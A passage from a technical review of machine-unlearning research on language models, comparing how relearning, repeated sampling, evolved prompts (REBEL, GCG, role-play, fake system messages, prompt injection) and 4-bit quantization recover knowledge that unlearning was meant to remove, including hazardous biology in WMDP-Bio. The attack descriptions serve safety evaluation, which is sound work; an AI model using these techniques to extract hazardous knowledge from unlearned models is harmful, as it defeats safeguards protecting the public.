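Their experiment is stronger evidence than the calculation. They overfitted a copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model to the WMDP-Bio test, then optimised a string on that copy using seven questions. Adding the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string might have carried answers from the copy, but it might also have helped the original model use what it already knew, or guess better.

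The answer format also affects how much accuracy fine-tuning restores. In Feng and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning restored accuracy when the model had to pick a letter. It restored much less, particularly for NPO, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the relearning and unlearning data had the same format, which can distort a comparison between a method trained on papers and one trained on questions.

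Hu and colleagues' results for RMU on Zephyr-7B show how much two measures can differ. The recovered shares in brackets are computed from their scores.

| | Multiple choice | Written answers, graded 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| RMU after relearning | 48.1% (83%) | 2.24 (9%) |
| RMU after resetting a layer and relearning | 40.3% (45%) | 4.84 (73%) |

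After ordinary relearning, the RMU model could pick the right letter but mostly repeated a single token when it had to write. Hu and colleagues recovered most of the written score by zeroing the weights of the layer RMU had corrupted and then relearning. The low score came from a failure to produce text, so judging by writing alone would have wrongly suggested that RMU had removed nearly all the knowledge.

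Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack may add and report results in several answer formats. Both practices would make it easier to compare the share of knowledge recovered across studies.

### A model that never saw the data

The most direct control is to run the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned the forgotten material. Any improvement in that model comes from new learning or better test-taking. Suppose fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's score from 28% to 60% and the control's from 27% to 32%. New learning and better test-taking then explain about 5 points of the unlearned model's gain, and the other 27 or so came from knowledge that unlearning had left behind.

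The control can also show that a method worked better than a relearning attack alone would suggest. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after a short relearning attack. The unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but all of them produced more on photographs of faces. Each result comes from a single run, but an evaluator who checked only whether forgotten images returned could have misjudged the models trained on digits.

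For knowledge from pretraining, this control requires pretraining a language model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did so several times, under a computing contract worth $476,000. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they first filtered out documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. Some versions of the filter removed such a document only if a classifier also flagged it. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents.

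The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one on hazardous biology questions but did about as well on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, leaving out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34 to 37%. When the models rated each answer without seeing the other options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24 to 27%, about the same as guessing.

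O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's entire biology forget set, going through its 24,453 documents twice. This took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, compared with at most 3,000 steps in the 2024 suite. Two runs used LoRA and two changed all the weights. The filtered models resisted the tampering throughout. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that existing methods applied after pretraining can withstand less than a tenth as much.

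Training on the forget set for 10,000 steps did not make up for the biology that the filtered models had missed. A short attack of a few dozen steps is therefore unlikely to have taught an unlearned model most of the subject.

The comparison isn't exact, because the filtered models were weaker than those in the unlearning studies. Even the unfiltered model scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A weaker model may learn more slowly.

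A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing models built the same way. O'Brien and colleagues applied RR, which they call circuit breaking, to the unfiltered model, alone and with added training against perturbed activations. They then fine-tuned these models and the filtered ones on Wikipedia articles. The hazardous knowledge quickly returned in the RR models, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles evidently taught little hazardous biology, so the RR models must have kept what they learned in pretraining.

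Practice at multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the gains either. Training on nearly 99,000 of them, with hazardous biology filtered out, raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and a filtered one by only about two points. But these models had already seen many similar questions, so a model that had seen fewer might gain more.

One attack, which perturbed the filtered models' internal activations, did raise their multiple-choice accuracy, but not their accuracy when they rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbations worked by triggering a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. Che and colleagues used a similar attack and scored it by multiple choice, so some of the apparent recovery may not reflect knowledge.

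Few comparisons of unlearning methods have a control model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten. Hu and colleagues ran one for TOFU, the memorised Harry Potter passages and the lists of names, but not for WMDP. Deeb and Roger ran one only for Random Birthdays. The WMDP comparisons by Łucki, Che, Fan and their colleagues used Zephyr, Llama 3 and Qwen models, which have no public counterparts trained without the hazardous biology. The evidence that those attacks restored old knowledge is therefore indirect. Some attacks succeeded with small fine-tuning budgets or unrelated training text, and others, such as pruning and direction ablation, teach the model nothing about the subject.

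O'Brien and colleagues released both the filtered and the unfiltered models. Other researchers could apply RMU, NPO and the other unlearning methods to the unfiltered model, attack the resulting models, and subtract the filtered model's knowledge gains under the same attacks from theirs.

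## How much do prompts alone recover?

A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach a model anything lasting. But it can contain a hint, and an attacker who tries thousands of prompts will sometimes get the right answer by luck. Both effects can be mistaken for recovered knowledge, as new learning can after fine-tuning. A control that runs the same attack on a model that never learned the forgotten material would detect all three.

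### Asking the same question many times

Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer. Public chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. An unlearned model may therefore give a harmless answer most of the time but occasionally give the answer it was meant to forget. Once it produces the first revealing token, it often gives the rest of that answer high probability.

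Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk by sampling k answers to each question and keeping the most revealing:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

Each S is the score of one answer, from 0 to 1. The main score for TOFU is the entailment score, which is 0 or 1 for a single answer. With that score, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers reveals the fact.

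To reduce noise, they draw 200 answers per question and average over all the sets of k that these contain. If c of the 200 answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, if two of the 200 leak, a tester who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing a leak, but for 128 answers the estimate is 87%.

Their TOFU experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 authors. It includes a control that most prompt studies lack, a model retrained without those authors. The last column, computed from their scores, places each method on a scale from the retrained model (0%) to the original (100%).

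| | 1 answer | 128 answers | Position at 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.886 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 81% |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.764 | 54% |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 47% |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0% |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | below 0% |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | below 0% |

NPO+ENT makes the model's answers less varied, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that has no connection with the BLUR benchmark.

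The retrained model produces 62% of the facts within 128 attempts, although it was never trained on them. A model without the facts could therefore reach most of NPO's 0.745 by guessing. The remainder reflects real leakage, since NPO scores clearly above the retrained model. GradDiff scores close to the original model. Without the retrained model for comparison, BLUR-NPO's 0.552 would also have looked like a serious failure.

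Guessing can succeed even on specific questions. One MUSE question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The retrained model was not trained on the article, but one of its 64 answers was the correct 669. The tester can pick out that answer when scoring because they know the truth, but an attacker would have 64 candidates and no way to tell which was right.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose RULE, which samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Combined with GradDiff, it scores 0.041 at 128 answers, far below the retrained model's score. The unlearned model therefore avoids the true answers more than a model that never learned them would. This avoidance can itself reveal a fact when there are few possible answers. Some TOFU questions ask for an author's gender, and if a model answers "female" all 128 times, a suspicious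 user could infer that the author is male.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling limits the model to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with more attempts when p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, which makes token choices more random, but it grew sharply when p was 1. A company that serves a model can fix p at a low value, but anyone who downloads the weights can set it to any value.

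On WMDP-Bio, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B leaked more in its written answers as the number of samples grew, while the NPO version produced gibberish and leaked nothing.

### Evolving a prompt for each question

An attacker can also vary the question. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) have a second language model rewrite each forget-set question and score the replies. The best rewrites become the starting points for the next round. The second model is supposed to try something completely different after a low score and make only small changes after a high one.

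The first round produces 1,500 prompts. The search keeps the best 20 and writes 80 variants of each, then continues with smaller numbers for three more rounds:

1,500 + 20×80 + 12×50 + 8×40 + 5×40 = 4,220 prompts

That is the maximum for each question, because the search stops at the first success. Attack success rate is the percentage of questions for which at least one prompt succeeds.

The first table gives results for 100 WMDP-Bio questions on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by OPTML Group. Leak@1000 means 1,000 samples without refining the prompt. IDKNLL and IDKDPO are rejection methods, and IDKDPO uses DPO's loss. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with lowered scores for the forgotten tokens.

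| WMDP-Bio, success in % | Direct question | Leak@1000 | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| UNDIAL | 26 | 51 | 85 |
| IDKDPO | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| NPO | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 21 | 24 | 31 |

The second covers the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% split, on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. AltPO rewards the model for preferring a plausible false answer to the true one.

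| TOFU-10%, success in % | Direct question | Leak@1000 | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| IDKDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| IDKNLL | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

REBEL beat repeated sampling in every case, but it used up to four times as many attempts. When Rybak and colleagues compared three search schedules on SimNPO, most of the distinct successes came in the early rounds. Variety of wording may therefore matter more than evolving the prompts.

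In their text, Rybak and colleagues attribute the 93% to a method called "IDK, AP", so the IDKNLL column may actually show results for IDK+AP. This may conflict with an earlier result, because Fan and colleagues' enhanced GCG search recovered almost nothing from IDK+AP. If the column does show IDK+AP, the method resisted one string tuned for all questions but not thousands of prompts tailored to each question.

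GradDiff had the lowest success rate on both tests, but this may be partly because it damaged the model. In the TOFU example that Rybak and colleagues print, the GradDiff model answers the direct question with only quotation marks.

### How much of this is knowledge?

On WMDP-Bio, REBEL succeeds if the right letter gets the highest probability under any of its prompts. Suppose a model knows nothing, and its choice of letter depends only on the wording. If ten of the wordings act as independent guesses, the model will pick the right letter at least once on

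1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%

of the questions. Most of the 4,220 prompts are probably too similar to count as independent, but ten is not many. Chance alone could therefore produce every figure in the REBEL column of the first table. The low figures for SimNPO and GradDiff could simply mean that these models tend to stick to one letter. In both SimNPO examples that Rybak and colleagues print, the model starts out with more than 80% on option B.

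Rewriting can also change what a question means. In one printed example, the new question is about a different effect. In another, a question about whether something is possible became one about whether it always works. The best answer may then be a different letter, regardless of what the model has retained.

Lucky guesses matter less on TOFU, where the model has to write the answer, but hints matter more because the prompt writer is given the hidden answer. It is instructed not to include that answer in its prompts, but it doesn't always follow the instruction. In one published trace, the hidden fact is that an invented author grew up in Karachi, which influenced her writing and her understanding of geology. The next two prompts both mention Karachi and geology. The model repeats both with some added detail, and the judge, another language model, scores the reply 0.95 and counts it as a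 leak.

The judge also made the opposite mistake in the same trace. The model had already named Karachi in reply to the direct question, but the judge scored that reply 0.20 and did not count it. Rybak and colleagues deliberately made the judge strict, and even replies scoring around 0.80 count as safe. They argue that its errors mostly make REBEL look weaker than it is. Missed leaks do have that effect, but the judge is not instructed to discount information the prompt gave away.

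Rybak and colleagues report no results for a model that was never trained on the forgotten material, although such a model would be easy to make for TOFU. Another easy check would be to give the prompt writer a false answer and count how often the unlearned model produces it. If REBEL could extract false birthplaces nearly as often as true ones, its success would be weak evidence that the unlearned model still remembered the true ones.

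Rybak and colleagues also compared REBEL with relearning. The NPO and SimNPO models had similar WMDP-Bio accuracy and similar relearning curves, but REBEL succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU, SimNPO was more vulnerable than NPO. They conclude that resistance to prompts and resistance to relearning are separate properties. That may be right, but the WMDP-Bio gap could also come from the SimNPO model's tendency to choose one answer letter.

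*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids much of this ambiguity. Its attack finds the words in a question that a model relies on when it answers correctly, and emphasises them in the prompt. The unlearned model then answers with greedy decoding, so a correct answer can't be due to chance in sampling. This recovered about twice as much as random sampling did. Because the emphasised words are already in the question, they can't reveal the answer, which makes this better evidence of remaining knowledge than a prompt written by someone who has seen the answer.

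### RMU at 16.5% and at 84%

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, adapted REBEL to four methods on TOFU's 1% split, which has 40 questions about two authors. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used eight kinds of prompt. The original model's average success rate was 87.5%.

| Success in % | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
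| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Fake system message | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Hypothetical framing | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Text completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

Gupta and colleagues group the authority and system-message prompts as prompt injection, the strongest category, with success rates of 82.5% to 90%. But the direct questions, which add little more than a request for a full factual answer, already succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. By this measure unlearning had hardly worked, so the elaborate prompts had little left to recover.

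TOFU's own statistic, forget quality, suggested otherwise. It was 0.92 or higher for NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, and 0.77 for RMU. But forget quality is a p-value, and a test on 40 questions can easily miss a difference. With so few questions, a success rate near 80% also has a standard error of about 6 points, so the first three columns don't distinguish NPO, SimNPO and AltPO.

The judge inflates the rates too. It scores each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counts as a leak. A human annotator checked ten replies and agreed with the verdict on seven. In one of the other three, the correct answer was that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model's reply was architect and journalist, which the judge scored 0.739. A model not trained on any facts about the author could have given the same reply. Gupta and colleagues report no attack on such a model, so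 it isn't clear how much of the 80% is made-up answers.

RMU's results differ so much between the two studies that the set-ups need comparing side by side.

| | Rybak and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Authors to forget | 20 | 2 |
| RMU, direct question | 0.25% | 82.5% |
| RMU, under attack | 16.5% | 84.3% on average |
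| What counts as a leak | The specific fact, by a strict judge | A score above 0.2 |
| What the rate counts | Questions, if any prompt succeeds | Replies |

Most of the gap exists before any attack, so the prompts can't be its main cause. In an example from Rybak and colleagues, their RMU model answers a direct question with a string of random capital letters. The other RMU model writes fluent sentences, though some are false, such as one crediting a novelist with books on computer programming. Forgetting 20 authors probably took more training than forgetting two, and a smaller model may break more easily.

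The difference in judging widens the gap between the two figures. A fluent false answer can pass the 0.2 threshold, as one did when RMU named the wrong genre for that novelist, but a strict judge would reject it. The difference in what the prompt writers knew should have narrowed the gap. Rybak and colleagues' writer knew the answer and had thousands of attempts, while the prompts that Gupta and colleagues print are mostly stock phrases around the original question. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much RMU leaks on TOFU.

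Gupta and colleagues also asked the 40 questions in seven other languages and counted only 2.95% of the replies as leaks. This is weak evidence that translating the questions doesn't produce leaks, because they measured word overlap with the reference answer instead of using the judge. If the references were in English, a correct answer in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese would share almost no words with them, and those three languages scored exactly zero.

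### Four attacks on the same checkpoints

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations could show, without any attack, how recoverable its knowledge is. They compared the activations for a question with those for the same question with different names. The differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

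To test this, they unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, NPO+KL and RMU. They ran four attacks on each model:

- GCG places its string after the question. They ran it on only five questions per model, those with the shortest answers.
- In-context learning puts five worked examples about the subject before each of 25 questions.
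- Activation steering adds the difference between the real and the renamed question to the model's activations. A score of 0.5 means no effect.
- Membership inference compares the probability of true answers about the forgotten subject with that of answers on unrelated topics.

Only the first two work through the prompt. The table shows averages of the per-run scores over models and subjects. One RMU run is missing. The first column is the word overlap between the model's answers and the true ones before any attack.

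| | Overlap, no attack | GCG success | Gain from examples | Steering | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0% | +4 points | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 53% | +2 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 84% | +2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| NPO+KL | 0.16 | 67% | −2 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| RMU | 0.10 | 98% | +3 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The first column shows that RMU left the answers as close to the truth as before, so GCG had little lost knowledge to recover, even though the results make RMU look barely resistant. Gradient ascent appears to resist GCG almost completely. NPO and NPO+KL raised the overlap between the answers and the truth. The NPO loss that Peleg and colleagues print has the opposite sign in its exponent from the standard one. If their code matches the formula, both methods trained the models to make the forget-set text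 more likely.

Peleg and colleagues checked for forgetting by requiring an overlap below 0.10 and little damage to other answers. Only 26 of the 44 runs passed. The overlap limit was easy to meet, since five of the nine original models were already below it.

The GCG scores must depend on something other than knowledge, because the attack never succeeded on an original model, which still had all its knowledge. The attack may have failed to run properly on those models. It can also make a model give a correct answer it doesn't know, because the search optimises each string to produce the start of the true answer. According to a figure caption, GCG scored zero on Llama-3 under every method, but the results table lists 100% for NPO, NPO+KL and RMU.

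Membership inference scores don't help compare the methods either, because the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the scores. Peleg and colleagues report moderate correlations, about 0.5 in absolute value, between scatter in the activations and scores on three of the attacks, but these correlations are only as reliable as the attack scores.

The small gains from worked examples agree with other studies. Che and colleagues dropped a similar attack because it consistently failed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that with examples in the prompt, the accuracy of RMU, NPO, SimNPO and a method called OrthoGrad stayed at or fell to about 24% to 28%. Only ELM's accuracy generally rose as the number of examples grew. ELM was also highly vulnerable to the prompt attacks of Che and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues, so its weakness isn't limited to one kind of prompt.

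### Finding out what to ask

All these tests start from a list of forgotten questions, which a real attacker may not have. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that an attacker can use the unlearned model to help build this list. Their attacker has the retained data but can interact with the model only through prompts. The attacker puts candidate names into standard question templates and looks for traces of unlearning in the replies, such as refusals.

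The attack identified the forgotten person or thing every time across three unlearning methods, three datasets and three models. It then reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, with up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying every combination. Such attacks are a particular problem for rejection methods, because a model that declines only questions about certain people reveals whom it was meant to forget.

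## How much does quantization recover?

Unlike the other attacks, quantization can undo unlearning by accident. A company that rounds its model's weights to save money could bring back the forgotten knowledge without noticing.

The simplest quantizer replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the step for N bits as

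step = largest absolute weight in the group / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.2. The step is then 0.2/8 = 0.025 at 4 bits and 0.2/128, or about 0.0016, at 8 bits. If unlearning moves another weight in the group from 0.0437 to 0.0455, rounding gives these values:

| | Before unlearning (0.0437) | After unlearning (0.0455) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2 steps = 0.0500 | 2 steps = 0.0500 |
| 8 bits | 28 steps = 0.0438 | 29 steps = 0.0453 |

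The change survives at 8 bits and vanishes at 4.

Unlearning usually makes small changes to a model's weights because large ones damage utility. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE uses a learning rate of 0.00001, while Meta trained Llama-3-8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. The retain loss also keeps the weights near their old values. If quantization rounds most weights to the same values before and after unlearning, the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

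Some small changes survive rounding, though. If a weight starts close to the midpoint between two steps, a tiny change can push it past the midpoint, and rounding then moves it by a whole step. If the weights are spread evenly between the steps, a change of 0.0018 pushes about 7% of them past a midpoint at 4 bits, and each of those moves 14 times as far as unlearning had moved it. The average change is the same as before rounding, but it is concentrated in a few weights. This arithmetic is enough to explain how unlearning can fail at 4 bits, but not to predict how much knowledge will return.

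### The first test, on MUSE

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, alone and with each of two retain losses. The first is ordinary training on the retain set, which turns gradient ascent into GradDiff. The second, marked KL below, penalises drift from the original model's predictions on that set. The table gives each method's scores for the Harry Potter books at full precision and after rounding to 4 bits. Utility is KnowMem measured on the retain set.

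| Full precision → 4 bits | VerbMem | KnowMem | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained model | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
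| NPO + retain training | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

The utility column is the best evidence for the rounding explanation. The four models trained with a retain loss had utility scores between 33.7 and 58.6 before quantization, and at 4 bits all four scored within three points of the quantized original. Rounding had undone both the forgetting and the damage that unlearning did to utility. The model trained with plain gradient ascent recovered nothing, but it was useless at any precision.

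Quantizing to 8 bits barely changed the forget-set scores. On the news articles, the more elaborate 4-bit quantizers GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as simple rounding. Both use sample text to limit the rounding error, but that text is general and unrelated to the forget set.

The study's best-known result is that methods with a retain loss kept 21% of the knowledge they should have removed at full precision, and 83% at 4 bits. The two percentages seem to have different baselines. For gradient ascent + KL, the paper reports a rise from 13% to 89%, which matches 13.0/99.8 at full precision and 75.6/85.3 at 4 bits, so the second figure is a share of what the *quantized* original knows. Averaging VerbMem and KnowMem over both datasets in this way gives 23% and 86%, close to the published figures. Measured against the full-precision original, the 4-bit average would be 62%. Quantization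 therefore restored most of what the quantized original knew, but much less than 83% of what the full-precision original knew.

A later table in the paper repeats the 4-bit scores exactly but gives different full-precision scores for three of the models. For NPO + retain training, it lists a KnowMem of 27.4 instead of 13.4. If the higher score is correct, quantization recovers much less.

### A larger learning rate, and its cost

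Quantization can erase small weight changes, so Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues made larger ones by raising the learning rate tenfold. To limit the damage, they updated only the 1% to 10% of modules where the forget loss had the largest gradients. They call this method SURE.

SURE greatly reduced recitation. With NPO + retain training, it lowered VerbMem at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0, but utility also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With NPO + KL, it lowered VerbMem from 70.9 to 16.1, but KnowMem was 36.9, slightly higher than without SURE and level with the quantized original model. The NPO + KL model therefore recited much less of the books but could still answer questions about them.

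With GradDiff, SURE removed nearly everything at both precisions, but the model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, dropped from 6.7 to zero. The paper acknowledges that SURE is also very sensitive to its settings.

Later papers try different remedies. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes unlearning with LoRA, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights around which the forget loss is flat, so that rounding errors change it less.

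### No recovery on WMDP

Fan and colleagues repeated the test with NPO and RMU on the Harry Potter books and WMDP. WMDP accuracy and MMLU are scored from 0 to 1.

| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harry Potter, KnowMem on the forget set** | | | |
| NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
| **Harry Potter, utility** | | | |
| NPO | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
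| RMU | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| **WMDP accuracy** | | | |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| RMU | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| **MMLU** | | | |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

NPO failed on the books much as it had in the first study. RMU's forget score fell instead, but its utility fell too, by more than half, so the quantized model had probably just become worse at answering questions. On WMDP, neither method lost any of its effect. The result was the same with Qwen2.5-14B, where NPO stayed at 0.36 and RMU went from 0.32 to 0.29.

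The first study had found the opposite for RMU on the same books, where 4-bit quantization raised KnowMem from 0 to 29.3. But quantization also raised that model's utility from 0 to 41.8, so it had repaired a broken model. The later test started with a working model, which quantization damaged.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on the benchmark and on what the method is supposed to remove. Part of the reason may be that models learn MUSE's forget set through fine-tuning but WMDP's subjects in pretraining. There must be other reasons too, because the first study also found recovery on RWKU, a benchmark that tests what models already know about 200 famous people, without fine-tuning them on it first. On RWKU's question-and-answer test, rounding to 4 bits recovered 44% of the lost score for gradient ascent, 16% for NPO and 43% for a model trained to refuse.

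The size of the weight changes may matter more, because larger changes are harder to round away. For WMDP, Fan and colleagues searched learning rates up to 0.00005, five times MUSE's rate. Their NPO model scored 0.46 on MMLU, while Che and colleagues measured 0.64 for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This gap also suggests that unlearning changed the model's weights a lot.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found a similar trade-off after applying six methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and quantizing the results to NF4, a common 4-bit format. Across a wider set of experiments, NPO and related methods lowered accuracy on the forget set by only 1.6 points on average, so quantization had almost nothing to recover. Applying these methods more aggressively on WMDP-Bio did lower accuracy to chance, but it also reduced MMLU scores to between 0.20 and 0.295.

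Models unlearned with methods based on gradient ascent did forget, and quantization then restored a little of the lost accuracy. The gain was 6 to 7 points according to the paper's introduction, but no more than 5 according to its abstract. Either figure is surprisingly low, because Sadhu and colleagues also found that the typical weight change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between NF4 levels. If rounding erased changes that small, as they argue, quantization should have restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The few weights that do cross the midpoint between two levels may preserve more of the unlearning than their explanation implies.

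The paper's own method, MANSU, changes about 3% of the weights and then enlarges every change that is too small to survive rounding. Quantization lowered the unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio by a further 4 points, and its MMLU score was within 3 points of the original model's.

### A pool of 150 models

Two methods on one benchmark are a small sample. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) used eight methods, with many settings, to make 150 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each intended to unlearn 20 of the authors in TOFU. They then quantized these models to NF4. For each measure of forgetting, they counted the models whose scores rose after quantization ("recovery") and those whose scores fell ("destruction").

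Falls were common. On two measures that depend on the text a model writes, scores dropped across many models. Lee, Kim and Jo point out that quantization can impair writing whatever the model knows, and that the usual stability formula, min(m/m′, 1), treats every fall as a perfect result. Here m is the score before quantization and m′ the score after it. They use

1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|)

which penalises changes in either direction. Among models that had kept at least 80% of their utility and counted as unlearned, word overlap with the true answers averaged 0.934 on this formula. A single model with that value would have moved by about 14%, for example from 0.40 up to 0.46 or down to 0.35. By contrast, the jump in VerbMem from 0.4 to 66.0 for NPO + retain training would score 0.01.

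A few models could have recovered a lot despite the average, but recovery on the scale seen with MUSE can't have been typical, even though the original model had learned about TOFU's authors through fine-tuning, as in MUSE. Most of the methods in the pool used learning rates between one and five times MUSE's, which again fits an explanation based on the size of the changes.

Lee, Kim and Jo mainly wanted to measure how deeply a method unlearns. They copy the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original model and check how far the probability of the forgotten answer drops. The score is 1 if it drops as far as it does with a retrained model's activations, and 0 if it doesn't drop. With each method at its best overall settings, AltPO scored 0.82, SimNPO 0.74, RMU 0.67, NPO 0.62 and the rejection method IDKNLL only 0.25. Quantization barely changed these scores (0.968 on the stability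 formula), so a method that looks shallow at full precision will probably look shallow at 4 bits too.

### Newer methods

Some newer methods make narrower changes to the model, which can make unlearning more or less robust to quantization. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) finds the layer at which each forgotten answer first becomes readable and removes the part of the activation that points to it. On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, its forget quality was 0.89 at full precision and 0.92 at 8 bits, but 0.30 at 4 bits. Kim and colleagues suspect that changing a single direction is too local to survive coarse rounding. Even 0.30 is well above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the 4-bit model still did not differ significantly from a retrained model on this test. NPO stayed at 0.24 and RMU rose from 0.14 to 0.35, though results varied widely between runs.

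FOM-UL mainly changes the layers that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou tested it on TOFU questions with a one-billion-parameter Llama model in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026). The table shows how much the models still remembered, on a scale from 0 to 10. The original model scored 5.80 at full precision, and the recovered shares are computed from that score.

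| | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Recovered at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 26% |
| SURE + NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 20% |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 | 58% |
| NPO + retain training | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 | 43% |
| GradDiff | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 | 109% |

At 4 bits, FOM-UL did no better than SURE + NPO on memorization, although it kept slightly more utility. In the paper's discussion, FOM-UL's residual memorization at 4 bits is 1.22%, but the 2.44 in its table corresponds to 24.4%. Most of the recovery had already happened by 8 bits, which conflicts with earlier studies and with the rounding arithmetic.

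Some methods also do well on MUSE. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* reports that its method's KnowMem on the news articles rose by 9 points at 4 bits, to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a quantized retrained model. On the books, the method's scores did not rise. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP with its representation method, though utility fell at 4 bits.

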